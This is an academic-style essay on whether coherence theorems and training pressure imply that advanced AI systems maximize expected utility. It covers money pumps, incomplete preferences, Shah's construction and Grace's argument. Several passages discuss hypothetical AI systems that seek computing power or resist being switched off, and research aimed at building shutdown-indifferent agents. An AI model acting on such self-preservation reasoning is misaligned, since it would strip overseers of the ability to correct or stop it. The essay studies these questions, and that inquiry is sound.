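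Several readers objected that "coherence theorem" had always been a looser term. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an article on the website for which Yudkowsky wrote the 2017 essay, also applies it to results that map consistent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure, which clearly includes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Thornley replied that the argument still fails under the broader meaning, because its first premise requires a connection between failing to maximize expected utility and losing something. One critic also said that nobody expected perfect consistency, since a powerful AI could violate the axioms in some trivial case that never arises. But Thornley was denying the weaker claim that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

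The readers have a point about the title, but Thornley is right that none of the theorems on the list supplies the premise. A money pump might supply it, but that depends on whether there is a better money pump argument for completeness.

### Four offers and a memory

Gustafsson had already noticed that the pump with A, B and A− doesn't force the agent's choices, and had designed one that does. The agent starts with A and gets up to four offers, and the trading ends if it accepts one. If it refuses all four, it keeps A and pays nothing.

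1. Pay one unit and keep A.
2. Pay two units and keep A.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay one unit.

Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B, even if either comes with a loss of one or two units. At the fourth offer it might go either way. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with B minus one unit, when it could have B for nothing, and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent avoids this risk by accepting B. At the second offer it is choosing between A minus two units and B, so again it might go either way. Refusing the first offer then risks losing two units instead of one, with no chance of a preferable outcome. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays one unit for what it already had.

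An agent following Thornley's policy would not pay, because it has nothing to guard against. It knows that if it refuses B at the third offer, it will also refuse B minus one unit at the fourth, and so keep A.

Gustafsson rules out this policy with a principle called decision-tree separability, under which only the options still available should affect what it is rational to choose, so having turned down A should not matter once A is gone. Thornley responds that a standard of rationality doesn't predict how agents will behave. Anyone predicting that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences would have to assume that the systems' choices won't in fact depend on options they have already passed up.

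Separability is a doubtful assumption for trained systems. A policy acts on a history that includes past offers, and training could produce a policy that takes them into account. A system that kept no record of refused offers would automatically satisfy separability and could not follow Thornley's policy.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the result beyond short sequences of known offers. It proposes a rule for agents that compare whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, discards any that another of these plans strictly beat earlier, and picks freely from the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both pumps that would force it into a loss and pumps that would only permit one. The proofs cover agents that keep re-planning and agents that reason backwards from the end, and they include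 cases with uncertain events.

Petersen is motivated by Thornley's hope of using preferential gaps to build an AI that doesn't resist being shut down. That approach would fail if every capable agent had to close its gaps. It would also fail if the rule against dominated plans gradually closed them by removing options, a worry known as trammelling. Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent knows the possible sequences of choices. For cases where the agent may encounter options it had never considered, Petersen proves a limit on how far its gaps can close.

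### One agent or a committee

Incomplete preferences can naturally be interpreted as the unanimous preferences of a committee. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Robert Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and obtains a set of expected utilities instead of just one. The agent prefers X to Y only when X scores higher on all of them.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar view by asking what utility function the world's financial markets maximize. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) summarizes his earlier argument that a market of utility-maximizing traders can be impossible to exploit without having a utility function of its own, because its preferences depend on its past. Each trade changes how wealth is distributed among the traders, an internal state that can't be seen from the market's total holdings. Wentworth concluded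 that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be viewed as a committee of utility-maximizing subagents.

On this view, a pizza eater offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom might keep whichever they already have, because a subagent vetoes each swap. Thornley notes that an agent made of subagents in this way is safe from the money pump that ends in A− but can miss a free gain. If it could swap A for B and then B for an improved A, it would refuse the first swap and never reach the second.

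Wentworth and Lorell later argued that the members would do better by making agreements in advance. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of two offers a two-member committee receives. On heads, the first member can gain 3 while the second loses 1, and on tails the gains and losses are reversed. The expected results of the four possible plans are:

| Plan | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
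| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only on heads | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only on tails | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both offers | 1 | 1 |

A committee that lets either member veto each offer as it arrives refuses both offers, although each member would have been better off if they had agreed beforehand to accept both. The other three plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative improves one member's result without worsening the other's.

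Each of these three plans also maximizes a single utility function, a weighted sum that gives the first member's utility a weight w between 0 and 1 and the second member's a weight of 1 − w. The heads offer is worth accepting if 3w is greater than 1 − w, which means w is above 0.25. The tails offer is worth accepting if w is below 0.75. A weight of 0.5 therefore leads to accepting both, a weight of 0.9 to accepting only on heads, and a weight of 0.1 to accepting only on tails. In general, if the committee can also randomize among plans, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

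An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid all dominated plans and still, once it has picked a plan, act like the maximizer of one utility function. A critic raised this objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, saying that Petersen's rule seemed to do all the trammelling at the first step instead of preventing it. Petersen's essay contains an answer, the example of a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way.

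Both points are correct, but they matter for different purposes. Before the mule sets off, adding a little hay to one option may leave it still undecided, whereas an indifferent maximizer would always choose the option with extra hay. A designer who wants an AI to have no preference about being shut down needs this difference. Someone who only wants to predict how a capable system will carry out a plan can often ignore it. The philosopher Adam Bales, who analyses the whole argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), suspects that the case for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour.

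### Continuity and the cost of consistency

Bales finds that the money-pump argument fails more straightforwardly for continuity, since nobody has a money pump against agents that violate it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk. Each payment lowers its risk of C, so the agent suffers no certain loss, though its choices may look foolish. Gustafsson also describes the argument for continuity as only almost a money pump. This gap is less of a problem than the one for completeness, because some formal models of choice do without continuity, and Bales suggests that one could also keep it as a simplifying assumption.

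Bales also doubts the second premise of the coherence argument. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. But a prediction about AI depends on how likely that situation is, because a weakness that is never exploited doesn't harm the system. Whether training exposes a system to such losses is therefore a separate question.

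Organizations with exploitable preferences survive under heavy competitive pressure. Suppose a company's board has three members. Alice ranks the options X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is the cycle in the first pump. Many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because such cycles seldom hurt them or because voting has other advantages.

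Maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world, or even behaving as if one did, can take an impractical amount of computation. Developers may also protect a system better by using their effort to make it better informed than by removing its inconsistencies. Fraudsters usually profit from their victims' false beliefs, and someone with perfectly consistent preferences can still believe a lie. Bales concludes that competitive development will probably push AI systems towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet, without necessarily bringing them very close to it. The evidence supports this claim, but not the argument's much stronger conclusion.

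### Preferences and actions

These arguments all start with an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. A trained policy supplies only actions or probabilities of actions, and we have to infer any preferences from those. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the arguments apply only to things whose choices might thwart their own preferences. A system without preferences can't be money-pumped, however strange its behaviour looks.

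Bales avoids questions about a system's inner states by treating preferences as dispositions to choose. Researchers could then, in principle, discover a policy's preferences by offering it pairs of options. But the policy receives each offer as an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and its learned response may change with the wording even when the outcomes stay the same. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also cover every lottery over the outcomes, including many that the system will never face.

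The harder problem is deciding what counts as an outcome. Suppose a robot drives from dock A to dock C, then to dock B, then back to dock A, using one unit of battery charge on each leg. If it cares only about which dock it occupies and about saving charge, it has acted as its own money pump, because it used three units of charge to end up where it started. But if it is a security robot, the completed round is itself an outcome it was meant to achieve, so the charge wasn't wasted.

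Gustafsson considers a similar escape, in which an agent claims that paying to keep A is a different outcome when it could have kept A for free. If agents could draw such distinctions without limit, any sequence of choices would count as rational, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them. This is a standard for judging an agent's preferences, and an observer can't use it to find out which distinctions a trained network's behaviour depends on. If researchers define outcomes in advance as final position and remaining charge, the robot's laps are evidence against its maximizing a utility function over those outcomes. But if the whole route can count as an outcome, a utility function that ranks the circuit highest fits every lap.

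## Why any behaviour can be described as maximizing utility

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that every possible behaviour, including the robot's laps, maximizes some utility function, so knowing that a system maximizes expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do.

### Shah's construction

Take any policy that picks one definite action after each history of observations and actions, and build a utility function in three steps:

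1. For every possible history, write down the action the policy would take next.
2. Give utility 1 to a complete history if every action in it matches this list.
3. Give utility 0 to every other complete history.

A system that follows the policy gets utility 1 however its surroundings respond. No policy can get more than 1, and a policy with any chance of departing from the list gets less on average. The original policy is therefore optimal, and only policies that act the same way in practice match it.

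One of Shah's examples is a robot that just twitches. If it either twitches or keeps still at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences. The robot maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the sequence it produces and 0 to every other sequence. Nobody can write this function down without already knowing the sequence, so it doesn't help predict what the robot will do.

Shah's version gives 1 point for each action that matches the policy and adds up the points. This fails if an action can end the run early. Suppose a policy walks a robot off a ledge at step 3 of 10, ending the run. Following the policy scores 3, but stepping back at step 3 and matching the policy for the remaining seven steps scores 2 + 7 = 9, so the policy doesn't maximize this utility. Scoring the whole history at once avoids the problem.

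For a policy that acts at random, the list of permitted actions can include every action it might take. The policy is then optimal, but so is one that always picks the same permitted action. No utility function makes randomizing strictly best, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the options' expected utilities.

The idea is older than Shah's essay and was first used as a reason for optimism. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses it to show that if safe behaviour is possible, some reward function makes it optimal. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a diamond-gathering agent gets reward only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. Programming those three moves directly would usually be easier.

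Saying that a system maximizes some utility function therefore rules out no behaviour, and it doesn't imply that the twitching robot wants to twitch. A robot built to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply. The robot that merely twitches does nothing to prevent a breakdown, and if it breaks down, the construction gives utility 1 to the history in which it broke at that moment. The usual worries about AI systems that acquire resources or resist shutdown concern systems like the robot built to twitch as often as possible, and no coherence theorem shows that a capable system must be like that.

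The construction doesn't refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, since the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. It also doesn't show that AI systems will lack goals. Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, and wanted the case for AI risk to rest on reasons like this instead of on the theorem.

### Restricting utility to states

The natural repair is to let utility depend only on the state of the world. Suppose a robot circles three docks, A, B and C, forever, although it could stay at any of them, and ignore its battery. At each step it gets the utility of the dock it occupies, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Let A be the dock with the highest utility, or one of them if there is a tie. Staying there is worth

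u(A) + γu(A) + γ²u(A) + … = u(A)/(1 − γ).

No route is worth more than staying at A, because no dock adds more than u(A) at any step. Circling replaces two of every three terms with u(B) and u(C), so it matches staying only if all three docks have the same utility. Therefore, no utility function over the docks makes circling strictly optimal. For example, if the utilities are 10, 9 and 8 and γ is 0.9, staying at A is worth 100 and circling from A is worth about 90.7.

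If the three utilities are equal, circling is weakly optimal, but so is every other policy. A constant utility therefore lets us describe any behaviour as maximizing utility, without Shah's construction. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that this description never makes a false prediction, but never makes an informative one either. Rajcic and Søgaard's maze without cheese is another such case. A useful claim that a system maximizes utility therefore has to concern a utility that varies and that the system can affect.

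Circling the docks can, however, be strictly optimal under a utility function over histories. If each move to the next dock earns 1 and each pause earns 0, then with γ at 0.9, circling is worth 10 and any pause lowers the total. Each reward depends only on the current dock and the dock one step earlier.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a related result for utilities that depend only on the state at some final time, in a world without chance or hidden information. Its main example is a system that always stays where it is, although it could go anywhere. It stays in X when it could reach Y, and stays in Y when it could reach X. Both choices are optimal only if X and Y are equally good, so the system's policy is optimal only if all states are equally good. The circling robot ends at three different docks from three different starts, so if it has time to reach any dock, its policy is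 optimal only if those three docks are equally good. The proof doesn't involve a trader or a money pump. But if utility can also depend on earlier steps, every policy is again optimal for some utility function.

So the restriction does exclude some behaviour that most people would call purposeful, such as the security robot's rounds, or keeping a promise, which depends on what was said earlier. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) accordingly treats goals as preferences over histories, or over probability distributions on them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current step. For example, suppose a robot should keep left in both of two corridors or keep right in both. If such a reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right must be equally good in each corridor, so keeping left in one and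 right in the other is optimal too.

The effect of the restriction also depends on what counts as a state. If a security camera records the robot's movements, the recording is part of the state of the building, so a utility function over states can reward any recorded series of movements. The restriction rules out some behaviour only if the observer chooses fairly coarse states in advance and leaves any log of the system's actions out of them.

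MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build such a choice into the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize. A system's score is how much better one can predict its actions by assuming it has a goal than by chance. A mouse that turns towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. But if the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

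One of their experiments shows that even a utility function over states can fit a policy too closely. They enlarged the goal area in a small grid world and computed an optimal policy for each version. The score for the actual reward fell as the goal became easier, because more policies would do well by accident. When they used a neural network to fit the utility function, the score stayed high, because the fitted function could reward only the goal squares nearest the policy's route.

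### Looking at other situations

In a later discussion, Shah granted that the claim is no longer empty if we know what a system would do in situations that don't arise. This is right only if the outcomes stay the same across situations. The construction already covers every possible history, including those that never happen, so considering them adds no restriction by itself.

If the outcomes are fixed, the share of choice patterns that fit a utility function shrinks quickly as outcomes are added. Three outcomes make three pairs, so an agent can choose from the pairs in eight ways. Six of these match a ranking and two are cycles. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns of choice, but only 3,628,800 rankings. About one pattern in ten million fits a utility function without ties, so fitting one is a demanding test.

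Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of an agent requires its policy to be the best response to one utility function in every context, and the rules for how the surroundings react can differ between contexts. To exclude trivial cases, they also require the policy to differ between at least two contexts. The table robot from the office building fails this requirement if its table stays the same however the building changes. The requirement still allows a constant utility, because that also fits a policy that changes for no reason.

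A simulation of voting by Jørgensen and colleagues shows that modelling a group as a utility maximizer can fail to predict its behaviour. In the simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on pollution levels. The researchers model each country as a single maximizer whose utility function has a fixed form with a few adjustable numbers. They then change the citizens' preferences and compare the model's predictions with a forecast that nothing will change. When the median vote decides, the model's error is 89% smaller than the forecast's. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, it is 9% larger, though random outcomes are hard for any model to predict.

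A critic of Shah's essay argued that such assumptions are usually easy to find. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so a biologist can predict that it won't waste much and then test the prediction. Shah agreed about particular systems, but was objecting to a more abstract argument that assumes only that a future AI will be intelligent, with no assumption about which resources or outcomes matter to it.

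### Requiring a simpler description

The utility function for the twitching robot is as complicated as the twitching. One could accept a utility function only if it is simpler than the behaviour it explains. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this test into a calculation that compares two kinds of description of an object moving around a grid. A "device" reacts to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10^14 deterministic rules. An "agent" heads for one of four coloured balloons and sometimes makes a mistake. Both kinds start with equal probability, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities as the object moves.

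The numbers below measure how surprising each path is under each description, so the lower number in a row marks the better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if goals may change | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| The same path, if the goal must stay fixed | 64.5 | 92.1 |

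The values are natural logarithms, so the straight path favours the agent by more than 900 to 1. The method gives definite answers, and it classifies circling as a reaction. But the answers depend on the list of possible goals, which the researchers wrote. If the list had included patrolling, the circling object might have counted as an agent too. The last two rows describe the same path, but the verdict reverses when the observer allows the goal to change. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer.

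A short description in terms of goals also leaves open how the system works. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of AlphaGo's policy network than a list of its weights, but the network can play Go well without searching ahead.

It is also hard to identify which goal a system has, because different goals can explain the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Shah's construction is one such division. Its reward is 1 for whatever the policy does, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward. Another division combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. A third penalizes whatever the policy does and uses a planner that seeks the lowest reward. All three are nearly as simple as the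 policy itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are simpler than any reasonable account of a person's aims and biases.

Simplicity therefore can't identify the goal unless we also assume something about how rational the system is. Orseau and colleagues assume that their agents usually choose the best available move. MacDermott and colleagues' measure leaves some of the ambiguity, since a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it.

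### Fernandez's reply

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses a connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposes that a system is goal-directed if modelling it as a utility maximizer is the best way to predict it. A program can predict the twitching robot by repeatedly printing "twitch". A program that models the whole world and works out which twitch has the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate. Someone predicting a chess program, however, would do better to ask how they would try to win than to calculate its next move by hand from the source code.

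Fernandez expects this to be the best way to model most systems more intelligent than we are. If so, those systems would probably seek computing power and try to avoid being switched off, because we would do the same if we had their aims.

Shah replied that this argument would also apply to laptops. Many people without technical training have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet laptops aren't about to take over the world. This objection works against a definition based on what a particular observer finds convenient, but less well against Fernandez's other version, which requires the shortest program that accurately describes the system to contain the maximizer. Changing the programming language changes the length of that program by at most a fixed number of symbols. But no general method can find the shortest program, and another reader pointed out that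 anyone who knew a system's behaviour in enough detail to make the comparison could check directly whether it would deceive people.

Fernandez's link is plausible, but it depends little on coherence theorems. He says that the details of expected utility may not matter much, and that something like preferences together with a reasonably accurate model of the world would probably be enough. His prediction about very intelligent systems also needs separate evidence. One argument for it extends the example of the table robot and its twenty doors. A table with an entry for every possible history would be too large to build, so any real policy must have a shorter description. But that description need not mention a goal; a random number generator wired to a motor, for example, can be described briefly without one.

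### Ngo's objection

Katja Grace has argued that anything with goals has a reason to become more coherent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a better argument for coherence wouldn't solve the main problem, because nobody has explained what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer. If we infer the utility function from behaviour, Shah's construction applies. If we appeal to the system's inner preferences, we need to explain what those are, and Ngo noted that Grace's definition still relied on behaviour.

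Ngo compares utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to a real patient's health, but a doctor couldn't learn from them what a healthy liver is. Another reader replied that a theorem showing how to assign such points to patients would be a great advance in deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver.

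The gap Ngo described is still open. Levine, writing in September 2026, treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work mathematicians have yet to do. Researchers can already measure a system's time horizon, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which it succeeds about half the time. This tracks how capable an agent is but doesn't show what its goals are, or whether it has any.

Ngo's objection is strongest against claims about AI systems in general. A claim about one system can be informative without a full theory of goals if we specify the relevant outcomes beforehand or limit the complexity of the utility function. Testing the system in new situations then makes the claim much easier to refute. But the coherence theorems provide neither restriction. A reader of the toy theorem complained that people switch between the harmless claim that a system can be represented as a maximizer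 and the alarming claim that it maximizes something within a restricted set. Justifying the second claim requires a reason to expect that training produces systems whose choices depend on the outcomes in that set.

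## When training removes exploitable behaviour

Training may make a system consistent even though no theorem forces an agent to be. If inconsistency loses the system reward, training should keep changing it until the losses stop. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) gives arguments of this type a general form. A selection theorem describes what sort of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit will favour across a broad class of environments. This includes the form of the agent's goals and beliefs, how they connect to each other and to its actions, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. Wentworth suggests that future theorems could explain, for example, why animals that stay in one place usually don't develop brains.

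Wentworth counts coherence theorems as selection theorems, although they show only that some strategies are dominated. The further step is to expect selection to favour the better strategy, all else equal. The follow-up, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, acknowledges that such results usually leave this step implicit.

### From dominated to selected against

*Understanding Selection Theorems* describes a prototype cleaning robot that prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, and then prefers an unpolished one. It gets stuck in the first room, applying and removing polish. A second prototype polishes the floor and moves on. A developer choosing between them will drop the first, because its flaw shows up in every room, ruins the whole job and is absent from the second.

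A money pump may have none of these features. Suppose a policy with two actions, like the one in the earlier training example, meets a money pump in a fraction q of its training episodes. It refuses the last swap with probability p, and refusing earns δ more reward than paying. With step size η, the average episode raises the parameter for refusing, relative to the one for paying, by

2 × η × q × p(1 − p) × δ.

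If any of the last three factors is close to zero, training hardly affects the flaw. With a step size of 1:

| How often the pump appears | Chance of refusing | Reward lost by paying | Average change per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 episode in 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 0.0005 |
| 1 episode in 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 0.00002 |
| 1 episode in 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0000002 |
| Every episode | 0% | 1 | 0 |

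In the third row, refusals would take about 54,000 episodes to rise from 1% to 50% if training followed this average. In the last row, the policy never tries refusing, so training cannot reinforce it. Neural networks complicate this because they use the same parameters in different situations. Training on similar trades could remove the flaw before the policy encounters the pump, and training on something unrelated could bring it back.

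For training to remove exploitable behaviour, the behaviour must also reduce the agent's reward. A strategy is dominated according to the agent's own preferences, but training responds only to reward. For example, a coding agent might waste hours of computing time and still receive full reward because its program passes the tests. If the agent had come to care about computing time, its strategy would be dominated, but training would not remove it.

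*Understanding Selection Theorems* lists what a coherence theorem has to assume before it applies to selection. The environment must select agents for how much they gain of some interchangeable, measurable resource, and the agents' actions must amount to bets that use up some of the resource and may return some. The best decision procedure is then equivalent to maximizing the expected amount of that resource. These assumptions fit a trading firm fairly well but fit animals less well, since reproductive fitness is a label that biologists apply, not a physical quantity that animals accumulate.

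Even when training removes a flaw, it may remove only that flaw. A policy could learn to refuse one particular series of swaps, just as a designer could correct one entry in the table robot's list, and still be exploitable through others. Among 100 outcomes there are 161,700 groups of three, and each could contain a cycle. But training might also remove cycles more generally. A policy that stores one score for each outcome needs 100 numbers and has no cycles, whereas one that stores a separate choice for each pair needs 4,950. If training exposes the policy to enough different trades, the scores are probably easier to learn.

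### Grace's argument

Katja Grace's argument doesn't depend on a trader or a particular training method. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. She objects that what matters is whether coherence makes some behaviour more probable, not whether it makes any impossible. Her argument has roughly these steps:

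1. Some systems have internal states that work like preferences, and these can conflict even if the resulting behaviour could pass for consistent.
2. The conflict wastes something that the system or its makers value, which gives one of them a reason to reduce it.
3. Reducing the conflict tends to leave the preferences close to where they started.
4. A system with less conflict wastes less effort, so it pushes harder towards what it prefers.
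5. Pressure towards coherence is therefore, on average, pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

To illustrate the first step, Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. That car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

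In the second step, an agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may favour coherent designs, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership whose extra classes are at times when they can't go. If the assistant wants good memberships and low bills but weighs them differently each time, both it and its user have a reason to change how it chooses, although an observer could also say that it wanted this exact series of purchases.

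The third step concerns where the change leads. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones. Grace expects it to settle on a price of about twelve, not to acquire an unrelated desire such as riding a dolphin. It is even less likely to end up like Shah's twitching robot. The fourth step is the most intuitive. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving won't get as far in either direction as one driver would.

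Even if the pressure makes the agent more determined, however, the third step leaves open what the agent will pursue. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, but each reversal produces a different ranking with a different favourite. The agent could also stop losing money without ranking the options at all, by remembering what it has turned down, as in Thornley's policy.

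Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She notes that people still make the inconsistent choices between gambles described earlier despite hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though engineers have sometimes quickly built machines that do things evolution took far longer to produce. On a page she later wrote for AI Impacts, she says that before an agent reforms itself, it must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to deserve attention, respond by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent might instead decide that the lost money was well spent, since it approved of every trade. She allows that the pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter.

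Training by reward could work without most of these conditions, because the update rule changes the policy whether or not the policy detects a problem. Whether it works then depends on the three factors in the formula above. A reader of Grace's essay similarly argued that environments that exploit an agent more reliably put more pressure on it, but that an easy fix for one narrow exploit relieves the pressure without making the agent coherent in general.

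Shah replied that Grace had defended a different step from the one he attacked. He agreed that an agent that already has goals in a weak sense has some reason to pursue them more consistently, though he didn't know how strong this effect was. He objected to the step from being intelligent to having goals at all. He thought it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system would not care about anything, and questioned whether GPT-3 did. Grace largely agreed. She thought of goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with a pressure on systems to become more goal-directed that probably vanishes at the lowest levels and has unknown strength elsewhere.

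Grace's first step raises Ngo's question about what a real system's inner preferences are. The example of the parked cars is persuasive because we know how to recognize two people and ask them what they want, but we don't know how to do that for the parts of a trained network.

Grace's argument therefore supports the claim that if training has already produced something like preferences, and conflicts between them lower the system's reward, further training will tend to reduce those conflicts. The argument doesn't establish how large the reduction will be, so that has to be measured.

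### Circular choices that selection favours

Animals offer a test, since natural selection has had a long time to remove wasteful choices. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports that honeybees, gray jays and hummingbirds all break a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, an animal that picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from just A and B. Biologists had tended to assume that breaking the rule wasn't optimal.

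McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favor 'irrational' behavior*, show that an animal that gathers food as fast as possible can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the options in front of it affect what it can expect to eat next. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) reached a similar result for animals whose best choice depends on their own condition.

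A simplified example shows how this works. A bird has two hours left before dark and may find three kinds of food:

- A beetle is worth 6 units and takes an hour to eat. It will be gone if the bird leaves it.
- Berries are worth 5 units for each hour of eating, and the bush stays where it is.
- A hard nut is worth 8 units but takes both hours to open.

| Food available | Best plan | Total | Best alternative |
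|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle and berries | Beetle, then berries | 11 | Berries for two hours: 10 |
| Berries and nut | Berries for two hours | 10 | Nut: 8 |
| Beetle and nut | Nut | 8 | Beetle, then nothing: 6 |

The bird picks the beetle over the berries, the berries over the nut, and the nut over the beetle. No ranking of the three foods fits these choices, yet a bird that chose differently would eat less. When all three foods are present, the best plan is again to eat the beetle and then the berries. Adding berries to a choice between the beetle and the nut therefore changes the bird's first choice from the nut to the beetle. The press release gives a similar example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Houses take different lengths of time to renovate, so a third house on the market can change which of the other two is the better purchase.

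The bird still maximizes a utility function over the total amount it eats, and a trader can't exploit it by offering the foods in turn, because offering them changes what is available. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* calls the violation only apparent, since the options on offer carry information. That is correct, but an observer can work out the total only if they know how long each food takes and which ones last. Someone who recorded only the bird's first choices would find a cycle and might wrongly predict that selection would remove it. They could make the same mistake about a trained agent whose tasks affect one another.

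Other cycles come from the way an animal is built. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces intransitive choices in a roundworm to individual sensory neurons. The presence of one option changes how a neuron responds to another, and the effect is stronger in one direction than the other. An evolved nervous system can therefore produce inconsistent choices, but the study doesn't show that the worms lose anything by them in the wild, where they may rarely meet the combinations of options that researchers offer them.

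Consistent choices do appear where they bring a clear benefit. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017) that male fruit flies rank genetically distinct lines of females in a consistent order. The ranking helps the males produce as many offspring as possible, and it largely persists when the researchers impair the flies' sight or sense of smell. Flies choose mates often and the choice directly affects reproduction, so the conditions for selection are met much better than in an artificial trade.

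### Selection on populations and markets

Selection can also favour choices that no individual maximizer would strictly prefer. *To maximize or randomize?* reviews a model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo in which every member of a generation faces the same random event. Suppose birds nest either in a valley or on a hill, and three years in four are dry. In a dry year, a valley nest produces three offspring and a hill nest produces none. In a wet year, the results are reversed.

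A bird that always nests in the valley has 2.25 offspring on average, the highest possible number, but a lineage of such birds dies out in the first wet year. If each bird instead picks the valley with probability 0.75, a large lineage multiplies by 2.25 in dry years and by 0.75 in wet ones. It typically grows by a factor of 2.25^0.75 × 0.75^0.25, or about 1.71, per year, and no other fixed probability does better in the long run. Because selection acts on the lineage, it favours randomizing here.

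The result depends on all the nests sharing the same weather. If each nest had its own independent weather, birds that always chose the valley would outbreed the others. Arthur Robson's *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility* (1996) shows that evolution favours maximizing expected offspring when risks are independent, but not when they affect the whole population at once. Ordinary training by reward averages over many separate episodes, so it resembles independent weather.

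Shared risk can also lead to choices that look pessimistic. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* compares strategies with the same average fertility and finds that the least variable has the highest fitness. For instance, a lineage that doubles every year outgrows one that stays level or triples with equal chances, since the second typically grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73, a year. An animal that cared only about average offspring would match this ranking if it treated the bad year as having a 63% chance. An animal with accurate probabilities and a utility equal to the logarithm of growth would match it too. Selection determines the choices here, but not which of the two descriptions is right. According to *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, a risk-neutral approach may predict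 stable pay-offs best, while other attitudes to risk may become competitive as selection pressure increases.

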